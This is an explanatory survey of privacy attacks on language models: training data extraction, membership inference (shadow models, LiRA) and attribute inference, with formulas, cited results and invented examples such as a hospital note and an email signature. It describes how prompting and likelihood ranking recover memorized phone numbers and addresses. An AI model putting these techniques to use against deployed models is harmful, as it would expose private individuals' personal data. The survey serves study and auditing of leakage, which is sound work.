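# Extracting private training data from deployed AI models through prompts

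## How a prompt can bring out training data, and what the attacker is assumed to have

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and then offer it as a chatbot or as a service that other software can call. Most of the model's output is new, but it occasionally reproduces a passage of its training data word for word, and the passage may contain someone's name, email address, phone number or password. Training data extraction means getting a model to output such a passage exactly or almost exactly. A related attack, membership inference, tries to determine whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Another, attribute inference, tries to deduce an unknown fact about a person.

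Early demonstrations used small models in artificial set-ups. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) instead attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They chose GPT-2 partly because its training data was already public. Without looking inside the model, they picked out 1,800 suspicious outputs, and GPT-2's creators helped them confirm that more than 600 were verbatim training text. One output gave a private individual's full name, street address, email address, phone number and fax number.

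### Why a passage can come out whole

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that really did come next in each document gets a higher probability. For a document $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a model $f$ with weights $\theta$, training lowers the loss

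$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log f_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_t$.

A model would score best on this objective if it stored the right next token for every opening in the training set, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Real models fall far short of this because they have too much text to fit and pass over it only a few times. GPT-2's loss on its training documents was only about 10% lower than on documents it had never processed. That gap is an average, so a model can handle nearly all its documents as instances of general patterns and still store a few of them outright. Many people nevertheless took small gaps of this kind as a sign that large models don't memorize.

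Generation uses the same probabilities. Software feeds in the prompt, draws a next token, appends it, and repeats. It may draw in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), draw only from the $k$ likeliest tokens (top-$k$ sampling), or always take the likeliest one (greedy decoding). Under sampling, the probability of a whole continuation $y$ after a prompt $p$ is the product of its steps, in the notation of Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*:

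$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t}).$$

The probability that a model outputs a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If each token of a 50-token passage has probability 0.5, the model outputs the whole passage about once in $10^{15}$ tries. At 0.9 per token it does so about once in 200 tries, and at 0.99 about three times in five. A long passage is therefore likely to appear intact only if the model gives nearly every token a probability close to 1, and a modest increase in the probability of each token makes the whole passage much more likely.

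In an invented example, a clerk ends every email with the line "Odile Farrant, Claims Desk, Pellworth Mutual, 555-0142", and the company's mail archive ends up in a training set. Each reply quotes the message before it, so the line occurs hundreds of times. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Privacy of LLMs* that signatures are one reason certain contact details recur so often in real email. Any decent model that had never trained on the line could guess that "Desk" might follow "Claims", but it would have only about one chance in ten of guessing each of the last four digits, or one in ten thousand of guessing all of them. If training has raised the probability of each of those digits to 0.97, the model gets all four right 89% of the time.

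The model's weights hold the signature as a tendency to continue text in one particular way, not as a stored file. A prompt only has to make the first few tokens of the line likely. After that, each token makes the next one nearly certain.

### Memorization, discoverable and extractable

Cooper and colleagues say that a model has memorized a training sequence when it assigns that sequence unusually high probability compared with similar text it never trained on, which indicates that the weights encode information about the sequence. Without that comparison, correct spelling would count as memorization. Extraction also requires the sequence to appear in the output, and a model can encode a sequence that no prompt reliably brings out.

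*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of memorization in terms of the prompt. $\mathbb{X}$ is the training set and $\mathsf{Gen}$ is the model's generation routine.

- **Extractable memorization.** The model extractably memorizes an example $x$ from $\mathbb{X}$ if an adversary without access to $\mathbb{X}$ can construct a prompt $p$ such that $\mathsf{Gen}(p) = x$.
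- **Discoverable memorization.** Suppose $\mathbb{X}$ contains a prefix $p$ followed directly by $x$. The model discoverably memorizes $x$ if $\mathsf{Gen}(p) = x$.

Discoverable memorization and extraction differ in where the prompt comes from. To test whether Odile Farrant's number is discoverably memorized, a researcher who has the mail archive prompts the model with the words that precede the number and checks whether the model produces it. To extract the number, an outsider who has never seen the archive must come up with a prompt that makes the model produce it. In the usual laboratory test of discoverable memorization, researchers prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and count a success if it returns the other 50 exactly.

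For a while the two measures gave very different results. Given about 50 tokens of true context, many models discoverably memorize roughly 1% of their training data, whereas the 2020 attack had verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's. Nasr and colleagues thought that either true prefixes work far better than anything an outsider can write, or outsiders were already extracting a lot of training text but couldn't recognize it. They repeated the earlier style of attack on models with public training sets, where they could look up every output, and found that the second explanation was mostly right.

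They also describe discoverable memorization as an upper bound on what a model has memorized. This is a little loose, because the test tries only one prompt per passage. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared the outputs of three open models with their full training corpora, in four pairings of model and corpus. In three of the four pairings, models given no prompt or a single common word reproduced about as much training text as they did after true prefixes, or more. Most of this was duplicated licences, code and templates, so we can learn little from it about secrets. Prompts that were ordinary sentences brought out far less. The longest stretch that an output shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens after these prompts, against 25 to 32 after a true prefix.

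Memorized text can also reach people who weren't looking for it. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized training example among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published for GPT-3.

Neither of the two definitions fixes how many tries the attacker gets. With random sampling this matters a great deal. If a prompt yields a passage with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of getting it at least once in $n$ tries is

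$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a model generates a signature with a probability of one in a thousand, an attacker needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of getting it. Cooper and colleagues found that even a probability of $10^{-21}$ for a 50-token passage can be evidence of memorization, because no passage in a comparable book outside the training data had a higher probability. Generating such a passage with 95% confidence would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries, which at a thousand queries a second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe.

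They therefore propose a stricter definition of extractable memorization. The passage must score above what comparable unseen text reaches, and a fixed procedure must also produce it with near certainty within a stated number of queries. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, 68.5% of the book meets the first condition, but only 12.3% comes out verbatim within 100,000 queries, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can only send prompts.

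### What the attacker sees, knows and can spend

A query-only attacker can send prompts and read replies but has no direct access to the weights or training data. Studies of such attackers differ in what else they assume the attacker has, which affects how widely their results apply.

Some attackers can see token probabilities as well as text. Carlini and colleagues assumed this in 2020 and used the probabilities to pick out memorized text. They generated many samples, scored how likely GPT-2 found each one, and ranked highest those whose likelihood was unusually high compared with a second measure, such as another model's estimate. In the best configuration, 67% of the selected candidates were verbatim training text. Commercial services often provide less access. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in 2025 by sending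 prompts and reading the text that came back, without token probabilities and with only the generation settings each company exposed. With that level of access, an attacker can ask repeatedly and count how often the same string returns, or look the string up elsewhere, though both take more work than reading a probability.

Attackers also differ in how much they already know about the training data. Makhlouf and colleagues compared three levels of prior knowledge on seven open models whose training data included the Enron emails, a public archive from a bankrupt energy company. Each run used 5,000 prompts. On GPT-J-6B, the largest of the seven, prompts with only the layout of an email and no real text brought out an average of 374 genuine addresses per run. Prompts made from the opening words of actual training emails brought out 413, and general sentences leading up to an address brought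 out only 114. For email addresses, having the real text helped very little compared with having only the layout. It helped more for phone numbers, where real openings brought out 180 per run and the layout alone brought out 76.

The last resource is the number of queries. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, build it into their definition of the attack. With a set of prompts $P$ no larger than a budget $B$, the attacker's haul from a model $M$ is

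$$E(M) = \{ d \in D_{\text{train}} : \exists\, p \in P \ \text{such that}\ \mathrm{sim}(M(p), d) > \tau \},$$

that is, every training example $d$ for which some reply comes close enough, with the threshold $\tau$ deciding how close. A threshold short of perfect similarity lets in near-verbatim copies. Budgets need not be large: in 2023 Nasr and colleagues recovered over ten thousand training examples from ChatGPT for about $200 in queries.

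That attack was untargeted, so any training text that came out counted as a success. A targeted attacker wants a particular person's number and can't use someone else's instead. The researchers who attacked GPT-2 said they extracted text indiscriminately to study memorization in general without building a tool against particular people.

An attack can recover thousands of strings and still pose only a small risk to most individuals, though the risk is much larger for those whose details the training data repeats. Across all 63 runs and 315,000 outputs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 1,843 of the 86,689 genuine Enron email addresses they could check for, so an address picked in advance had about a one in fifty chance of being recovered. This figure doesn't measure targeted attacks, which would use prompts about the person in question and might do better.

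An attacker who holds the weights is in a much stronger position. They can compute the exact probability of any string without waiting for the model to produce it, which makes it possible to measure a probability as small as $10^{-21}$. They also choose the decoding method and face none of the refusals or output filters that a company adds to its service. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller, often private dataset. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks to extract this data often assume access to the weights from both before and after fine-tuning. One method searches a large pool of text for examples that would have moved the weights in the direction they actually moved. A fine-tuning service gives customers an intermediate level of access. They can't see the weights, but they can submit examples to train the model further,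 which changes its behaviour in a way that a prompt can't.

### Weights and context

A secret in a deployed chatbot's reply can come from several places. It may be stored in the model's weights or in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Many products also search a database or the web and add what they find to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some also keep notes on a user's earlier chats and add those to the input.

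Of the items on that list, only the weights carry training data. The rest is text in the model's context, the input it uses to write this one reply. A capable model can copy a passage from its context whether or not it was trained on that passage. Cooper and colleagues showed this with OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model. They asked it to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and it repeated both sets at equal rates.

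The remedies differ as well. If a chatbot discloses a retrieved document, the operator can stop the leak by deleting the document or restricting who may search for it. Odile Farrant's signature in the weights has no record to delete, so the developer has to alter or retrain the model, or try to block the number in the model's output. Stored chats can also move from the context into the weights if a company later trains on them. Fine-tuning data is in the weights from the start, and Du and colleagues expect models to memorize more of it because the datasets are small and developers often train on them several times.

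Surveys differ on what they group under training data extraction. Zhao and colleagues separate it from stealing hidden prompts and from copying a model's abilities by training another model on its replies. Du and colleagues include recovered prompts and retrieved documents under that heading, though as a separate stage. From here on, "leak" means a leak from the model's weights.

### When a reply contains a phone number

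A model that has learned what contact details look like will readily generate strings that resemble them. On GPT-Neo-1.3B, a smaller open model, Makhlouf and colleagues collected an average of 1,632 distinct email-like strings per run, of which 27 matched addresses in the Enron training data. Of 939 strings formatted like phone numbers, 15 matched. Counting every plausible-looking string would have overstated the leak about sixtyfold. Because they could check only against Enron, a few of the unmatched strings may have been real details from other parts of the training set, but the great majority were probably invented.

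A match doesn't prove that the model memorized a string, because a model can also produce a true string by following a pattern. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that email addresses are guessable when an employer forms all of them from first and last names. Phone numbers seem harder to guess, but the lines in one office may share all but their last four digits. The person's details are exposed whether the model memorized or guessed them.

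A long exact match is strong evidence that a model memorized the text rather than guessed it. Nasr and colleagues counted an extraction only when at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the training data. They had found that news articles written after the training sets were assembled never shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with them, excluding quotations, and they doubled that figure to be safe. A match on a short string, such as a phone number of fewer than 10 tokens, is weaker evidence because a model can produce one without having memorized it. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 written too late to be in it. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the first group and about 1.8% of the second, which it cannot have memorized. At 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the first group and only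 one passage from the second, and that text turned out to be in the training data.

News reports of chatbots giving out private numbers seldom allow this kind of check. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) reports that a software developer in Israel began to receive customer-service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. The article describes the idea that such numbers come from training data as an assumption. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a 39-year-old Spanish engineer named Fernando. Between August and October, he received at least eight messages or calls meant for businesses, including an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. Where he could trace the cause, Gemini Flash had usually given his number as the business's, and ChatGPT had done so in one case.

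The number is real, and two companies' chatbots produced it. They may have memorized a web page where it once appeared, looked it up at the time, or made up a number that happened to be his. To tell which, someone would have to know whether the system searched the web before answering, find the number in the training data, and compare how readily the model produces it with how readily it produces similar numbers that were never in that data.

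## How extraction differs from membership inference and attribute inference

Membership inference uses the same comparison that would show whether a chatbot memorized a phone number. Researchers developed membership inference and attribute inference on small prediction models several years before the attack on GPT-2, and extraction attacks have used ideas from membership inference ever since.

### One patient record under each attack

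Suppose a hospital's files contain this discharge note: "Marta Ilvane, 52, Corrow Street, admitted 9 March with a broken wrist, hepatitis C positive, discharged 11 March, phone 555-0163." The hospital trains a language model on its notes so the model can draft new ones. It also trains a small model on the same patients' data to predict how long someone will stay. Different attacks on these models could expose different information about Marta.

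| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What comes back | How researchers score it | Harm to Marta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership inference | The whole note | Yes or no: the note was in the training data | Share of true members caught, against share of non-members wrongly flagged | Someone learns that she was a patient there |
| Attribute inference | The note without the hepatitis entry | A value for that entry | Share of correct guesses, compared with guesses made without the model or about people outside the training data | Someone learns her diagnosis |
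| Extraction | Possibly nothing, or a few words that precede the target | The text of the note | Number of outputs that match training text, or share of target passages recovered | A stranger learns everything in the note |

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of leakage, and attribute inference and extraction as stronger attacks that recover part or all of a training record. A membership inference attacker already has the record and learns only whether the model was trained on it. How much that reveals depends on the dataset. If all the training records come from patients with one disease, membership reveals that a person has the disease, whereas membership in a dataset of public web pages usually reveals only that the developer collected a particular page.

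### Detecting a record the attacker already has

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, attacked classifiers, which sort an input into one of several classes and report a probability for each. Classifiers often respond differently to records they were trained on, typically with more confidence, but an outsider doesn't know how much confidence suggests that a record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues therefore trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using training data they chose themselves. They labelled each shadow model's outputs "in" or "out", according to whether the record was in that model's training data. They then trained another classifier to distinguish the two groups and applied it to the target's outputs.

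They tested this on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 retail transaction records. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's and 74% against Amazon's. Guessing would score 50% if half the test records were members. Against Google's, accuracy was still 90% when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic data. On a Texas hospital discharge dataset, accuracy exceeded 70%.

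A much cheaper test does almost as well. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, simply looked at the model's loss on the record, since training pushes loss down on the records it uses. In their simplest version the loss $\ell$ can't exceed some constant $B$, and the attacker answers "not a member" with probability $\ell/B$. They define the attacker's advantage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and for this attack it comes to

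$$\mathrm{Adv} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{population}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}[\ell]}{B}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the model's average loss on the general population and on its training set, the usual measure of overfitting. For a classifier with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the attacker calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. If the model is right on every training record and on 80% of other records, the advantage is 0.2. Overfitting is therefore enough to give an attacker an advantage, but it isn't necessary. Yeom and colleagues also built a training procedure that secretly stores membership information in a model that hardly overfits.

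In this example, an attacker with an advantage of 0.2 catches every member but also flags 80% of non-members, so the attack cannot confidently identify any individual member. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should measure how many members an attack catches when it is allowed to flag at most one non-member in a thousand. Most earlier attacks did poorly on that measure.

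Their own attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, was ten times more powerful at low false positive rates. Its main idea is to judge each record against itself. Some text is easy to predict whether or not a model has trained on it, so one loss threshold for all records mostly separates easy text from hard text. LiRA instead uses many reference models, some trained with the record $x$ and some without. It fits one bell curve to the losses of each group, and then asks which curve better explains the target model's loss $f_\theta(x)$:

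$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{IN}}(f_\theta(x))}{p_{\text{OUT}}(f_\theta(x))}.$$

Suppose reference models trained on Marta's note average a loss of 2.00 per token on it, and models not trained on it average 2.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group. If the hospital's model has a loss of 2.05, the likelihood ratio is $e^3$, or about 20 to 1 in favour of membership.

### Guessing a missing field

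Attribute inference begins with an incomplete record. In work that Yeom and colleagues describe, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues used a model trained on medical records to infer a patient's genotype from the rest of the record. The attacker knows the other fields $v$ and the true value $y$ of whatever the model predicts. They try each possible value $t_i$ of the missing field, see how far the model's prediction $A(v,t_i)$ then lies from $y$, and choose

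$$\hat t = \arg\max_{t_i} \; \Pr[t_i]\; f\big(y - A(v,t_i)\big),$$

where $\Pr[t_i]$ is how common the value is in the population and $f$ is how probable an error of that size is.

Marta stayed two days. Suppose the hospital's model predicts 2.1 days for someone like her with hepatitis C and 1.4 days without it, and its errors have a standard deviation of half a day. A two-day stay is therefore about twice as likely if she has hepatitis C. But if only 1% of patients have it, the attacker's estimate for her rises only from 1% to 2%, and the best guess is still that she doesn't have it. The attack works much better when the missing field strongly affects the prediction or when its possible values are all fairly common.

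This attack is often called "model inversion" when only the sensitive field is missing. The same name is used for another of Fredrikson's attacks, which queries a face-recognition model to reconstruct a face. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) describes the aim of that attack as retrieving the actual training photographs. Shokri and colleagues disagree, arguing that model inversion brings out features that characterize a class and doesn't produce a real member of the training set. If a class consists of one person's photographs, a typical face for the class may well look like that person, which could harm them but isn't extraction.

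### Does attribute inference need a leak?

The attack on Marta's diagnosis would work equally well on a patient of another hospital whose data the model never used, because it relies on a general relation between hepatitis C and length of stay. Shokri and colleagues use this to argue against treating every such inference as a privacy breach. If a study finds that a visible trait goes with a genetic risk, anyone can apply the finding to anyone who has the trait. The model's builders can't prevent such inferences by training on different patients' data, and a model that revealed no such relations would be useless.

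Jayaraman and Evans checked how much of the published success of attribute inference came from population statistics. Using census and hospital data, they compared imputation, which fills in missing values statistically without access to the target model, with four attacks that query the model. In three of four tests, three of the attacks were less accurate than always guessing the most common value. The fourth, which also used population statistics, did about as well as imputation. They conclude that earlier methods had revealed nothing about the training data that an attacker with the same background knowledge couldn't have worked out without the model.

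One reply, which they credit to Graham Cormode, is that the person concerned is no better off. If a released model lets an insurer guess Marta's diagnosis more accurately, she has lost privacy whether or not her own note was in the training set. Another reply is that imputation needs good statistics, which an attacker may not have. Jayaraman and Evans used each method to pick the 100 hospital patients it rated most likely to be Hispanic. An attacker who began with 5,000 records from the same population got 62 right by imputation and 60 by querying the model. An attacker with only 50 records got 24 right by imputation and 33 by querying the model, and so had learned something about the population from the model.

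They also found an exception to the objection. Attackers who could inspect the model's internal activity, which a query-only attacker can't do, got all 50 right in the 50-record case and reliably identified some people whom imputation would have missed.

Much of the disagreement is about which baseline to use. Yeom and colleagues compare the attacker's success on people in the training data with success on people outside it, which measures what Marta risks by letting the hospital use her note. Jayaraman and Evans compare success with and without the model, which measures how much releasing the model adds to what an attacker knows about anyone. An attack can score zero on the first comparison and well above zero on the second. The choice of baseline also affects which defences appear to work. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change what a trained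 model does, bounds the first quantity, but Jayaraman and Evans found that it did not stop attacks that rely on correlations across the whole dataset.

Large language models also allow a kind of attribute inference in which the evidence is in the prompt. Someone could paste in a few of Marta's forum posts, which mention a tram line, a school reunion and a sore wrist, and ask the model where she lives and how old she is. A capable model may guess well because its training covered general facts about trams and school years. It can do this even with posts she wrote after its training ended, and removing her discharge note from the training data would make no difference. The guess may hurt her as much as a leak would, but a correct answer isn't evidence that the model memorized anything about her.

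### What success at one attack implies about the others

A passage counts as extracted only if it was in the training data, so extraction implies membership. But a confirmed match shows only that the words were somewhere in the training data. If a court filing quotes Marta's note, the output can't show whether the model learned the note from the filing or from the hospital.

Yeom and colleagues measure attribute inference by how much better an attack does on training records than on others. An attack with this advantage can also be used to infer membership. To test whether a complete note was in the training data, an attacker hides the hepatitis entry, runs the attribute attack, and answers "member" if it fills in the right value. This test's true positive rate minus its false positive rate equals the attribute attack's advantage. An attack that guesses equally well on everyone gives no information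 about who was in the training set.

The reverse, using a membership test to recover missing data, is harder. An attacker can complete the note with each possible value of the missing entry and see which version passes the test. Yeom and colleagues tried this, and it beat Fredrikson's attack by a wide margin when models overfit heavily, but they had no theorem guaranteeing that it works in general. The approach also works less well as the missing part gets longer. A yes-or-no diagnosis has only two candidates, while the last four digits of a phone number have 10,000. A test that wrongly passes one non-member in a thousand would let through about ten false numbers along with the real one. A whole unknown note has far too many candidates to test. Extraction avoids this search because the model makes the right next token likely at each step.

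Membership therefore doesn't imply extractability, because membership inference needs training to have changed the text's probability noticeably, while extraction needs that probability to be high. For Marta's note, a loss of 2.05 per token corresponds to a typical token probability of about 13%, compared with 10% for models that never trained on the note. LiRA can detect that difference, but if the note is 50 tokens long, the model would generate it only about once in $3 \times 10^{44}$ tries.

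### Strong membership inference on language models

LiRA's reference models should resemble the target, and training even one more large language model is usually too expensive. Most work on language models has therefore used attacks that need less computation, such as reading the loss or the probabilities of the least likely tokens. Several studies reported an AUC, or area under the curve, of around 0.8. The AUC is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But these studies took members from before the model's training cut-off and non-members from after it, so an attack could succeed by distinguishing older texts from newer ones. When researchers drew both groups from the same source, the attacks often barely beat guessing.

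In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier attacks did poorly because they used too little compute or because language models reveal little about membership. They trained over 4,000 models of the GPT-2 design, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a large collection of web text. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of passages, so members and non-members differed only by chance. They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models.

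The strong attack had limited success. When models were trained with one pass over the data and about 20 tokens per parameter, which is typical of large training runs, its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. For the largest model it was 0.553, and the AUC did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%, so a bigger version of the same attack would probably gain little.

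Membership inference worked much better when models made repeated passes over their data. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its dataset, while one trained twice over half as much data had 0.744. With 140 million parameters and only about 500,000 passages, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.944 after three, and was close to 1 after thirteen. Hayes and colleagues meant these runs as checks on the method, but the results also suggest that membership inference is a more serious threat to fine-tuned models, which make repeated passes over their data, than to a model trained on web data in a single pass.

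Their conference version, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, suggests that the attack is even weaker for individual records. They retrained the target on the same data and changed only the random seed, which determines the order of the passages. For many passages, LiRA's classification changed so often between runs that it was statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. So even with an AUC of 0.68, LiRA's classification of Marta's note can depend mostly on chance in training.

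Hayes and colleagues compared membership inference with extraction on one model with 140 million parameters. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA scored highest, 713 were in the training data. The researchers took the first 50 tokens of each and computed how likely the model was to produce the next 50. Even the most extractable of the 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with a 90% chance of success. They report no correlation between a passage's vulnerability to membership inference and its vulnerability to extraction.

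This is good evidence that a passage can be detectable without being extractable, but weaker evidence that detectability and extractability are unrelated in general. The model was small and was trained for a single pass over its data, so it may have had very few extractable passages. The test also began with passages that were easy to detect, so it can't show how LiRA would score passages that a larger model reproduces verbatim.

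Pooling evidence makes membership inference more practical. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) combined weak signals from many paragraphs and succeeded for whole documents and datasets, on both pre-trained and fine-tuned models. Such a test might show that a model trained on the hospital's archive even if nobody could show that it trained on Marta's note.

### Membership scores inside an extraction attack

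Unlike membership inference, extraction attacks use membership scores to pick out which of the model's own outputs are most likely to be training text, as the 2020 attack on GPT-2 did.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, measured how much the choice of score matters. Their attacker can see token probabilities and already has the 50 tokens that precede each target. They tested GPT-Neo-1.3B on passages that occur only once in its training data. The model generated 20 candidate continuations for each opening, and the attacker used a score to choose one. The simplest score is likelihood, the probability the model assigns to a continuation. On 15,000 passages, choosing the most likely continuation gave the exact training text 49.0% of the time. The best of the more elaborate scores reached 49.2%, and some did clearly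 worse.

Model size mattered far more. On a smaller set of 1,000 passages, selecting continuations by likelihood gave the right one for 19.8% of passages with a 125-million-parameter model and 70.6% with GPT-J-6B. The benchmark uses passages chosen to be fairly easy to extract, so these rates would be lower for ordinary training text.

About half of the chosen continuations were wrong, and an attacker would want to know which ones. Membership scores helped more with this. The best score compares how likely a continuation is after its true opening with how likely it is on its own. It separated correct from incorrect extractions with an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.833 for likelihood. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong continuations, it accepted 44.8% of the correct ones, compared with 39.4% for likelihood. A classifier based only on which words occurred, without querying the model,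 had an AUC of 0.642, so most of the signal came from the model.

The scores help more with confirming than with choosing, probably because they correct for how hard a passage is to predict. All 20 candidates follow the same opening, so they share much of that difficulty. Confirmation compares continuations of different passages, where difficulty varies more and the correction is more useful.

These AUCs are much higher than those of Hayes and colleagues, but the task is easier. Al Sahili and colleagues asked whether a passage the model had just generated was exactly right. Hayes and colleagues asked whether the model had trained on a given natural passage, including the great majority that it would never generate.

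Al Sahili and colleagues then fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on Enron emails that contained phone numbers. Prompted with the text before each number, the Llama model reproduced 33.5% of the numbers that occurred once in the fine-tuning data, and the Qwen model reproduced 44.8%. For numbers that occurred five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. Because these emails are public, the models may have learned some of the numbers before fine-tuning. Likelihood separated correct from incorrect numbers with an AUC of about 0.91 for both models. The more elaborate score was slightly better on Qwen and worse on Llama. An attacker who can see probabilities can therefore tell real numbers from invented ones fairly well without a specialized method.

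### Audits that run only one attack

Developers measuring how much a model leaks often run just one of these attacks. *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization* (Tao and Shokri, 2026) calls membership inference the standard method for quantifying privacy. This choice is reasonable because if no attacker could ever tell members from non-members, no attacker could extract text specific to the training set either. But an audit that finds little leakage shows only that the attacks tested did badly, usually on average.

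An average over all records can easily miss memorized text. If a model recited one in 10,000 of its training passages and treated the rest exactly like unseen text, a membership attack that detected every recited passage would raise the AUC only from 0.5 to 0.50005. With seven million training passages, the model would still be reciting 700 of them. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss closely tracks LiRA's success. The ratio is easy to monitor because it requires no attack, but it can miss memorized text for the same reason, since it is one number for the whole model. An auditor concerned about recitation has to look at individual records at very low false positive rates, or try to extract them.

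Testing only for extraction can miss membership inference and attribute inference. A hospital could prompt its model a million times and recover no notes, yet an insurer could still use the model to confirm that Marta was a patient. A model that resists both extraction and membership inference may still help someone guess her diagnosis from her other details. To measure that risk, the auditor has to compare guesses of the missing entry made with and without the model, both for patients who were in the training data and for patients who weren't.

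## Mathematical results on why models memorize and what can be guaranteed

Theorists have shown that, on some kinds of data, a model that learns general patterns without memorizing anything would be less accurate than one that memorizes. They have also found a way to limit what any attacker can learn about a single training record, but it reduces accuracy for much the same reason.

### Why an accurate learner may have to memorize

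*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats data as a mixture of many kinds of example. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles. A few kinds are common and many are rare, so a training set of $n$ examples contains many kinds exactly once. Some of these kinds have a frequency near $1/n$ and are likely to come up again. Others are so rare that they will almost certainly never come up again. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two, so to do well on the kinds that recur, a learner has to memorize the useless examples too.

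Suppose a hospital has a million notes. Half of all notes concern kinds of case that each account for one note in a million, and the other half concern kinds that each account for one in a trillion. About 684,000 kinds will appear exactly once in the hospital's files. About 184,000 of these are the more common type, and together they make up 18% of future notes. A model that ignored every note whose kind appears only once would be unprepared for that 18%. Memorizing all of those notes would mean also storing about 500,000 that the model will almost certainly never need.

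Feldman's definition of memorization concerns labels, not whole texts. If $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ the training set and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$, then

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

This is how much more often the trained model $h$ gives the label $y_i$ for input $x_i$ when the example was in its training data. The argument assumes that the learner doesn't know in advance how frequent each kind of example is and can't work out the label of a rare kind from other kinds.

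His main theorem quantifies how much accuracy a model loses for each single example it gets wrong. He applied it to a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, he calculated that a learner that fits its data poorly would lose about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

That theorem turns out to be wrong as stated. Assylbekov and Takhanov (2026), in *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting*, point out that Feldman estimates a kind's frequency only from how often that kind appeared, whereas the counts of all the other kinds also carry information about it. In their smallest counterexample the error is slight: the formula gives a cost of 0.3317 and the true cost is 0.3302. In others the formula overstates the cost by a factor that grows exponentially with the sample size, although the cost itself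 shrinks towards zero. Their corrected bound is

$$\text{excess error} \;\ge\; \sum_{x \text{ seen in training}} q_x\, e_x,$$

where $q_x$ is the expected frequency of $x$ given the whole sample, and $e_x$ is the probability that the model gets $x$ wrong. Since $q_x$ is always positive, failing to fit an example still costs accuracy. But the 7-point figure currently has neither a valid proof nor a refutation.

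Experiments on image models support the general idea. Feldman reports that accuracy fell significantly when he and Chiyuan Zhang removed memorized examples from training sets. In an experiment in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), suppressing memorization stopped a model from learning classes with fewer than 80 training images. Accuracy on larger classes improved in some cases but not in others.

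### Tasks that force a model to store irrelevant details

A model could memorize the label "two-day stay" for Marta Ilvane's note without storing her phone number. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) shows that high accuracy on some tasks requires memorizing much more than the label.

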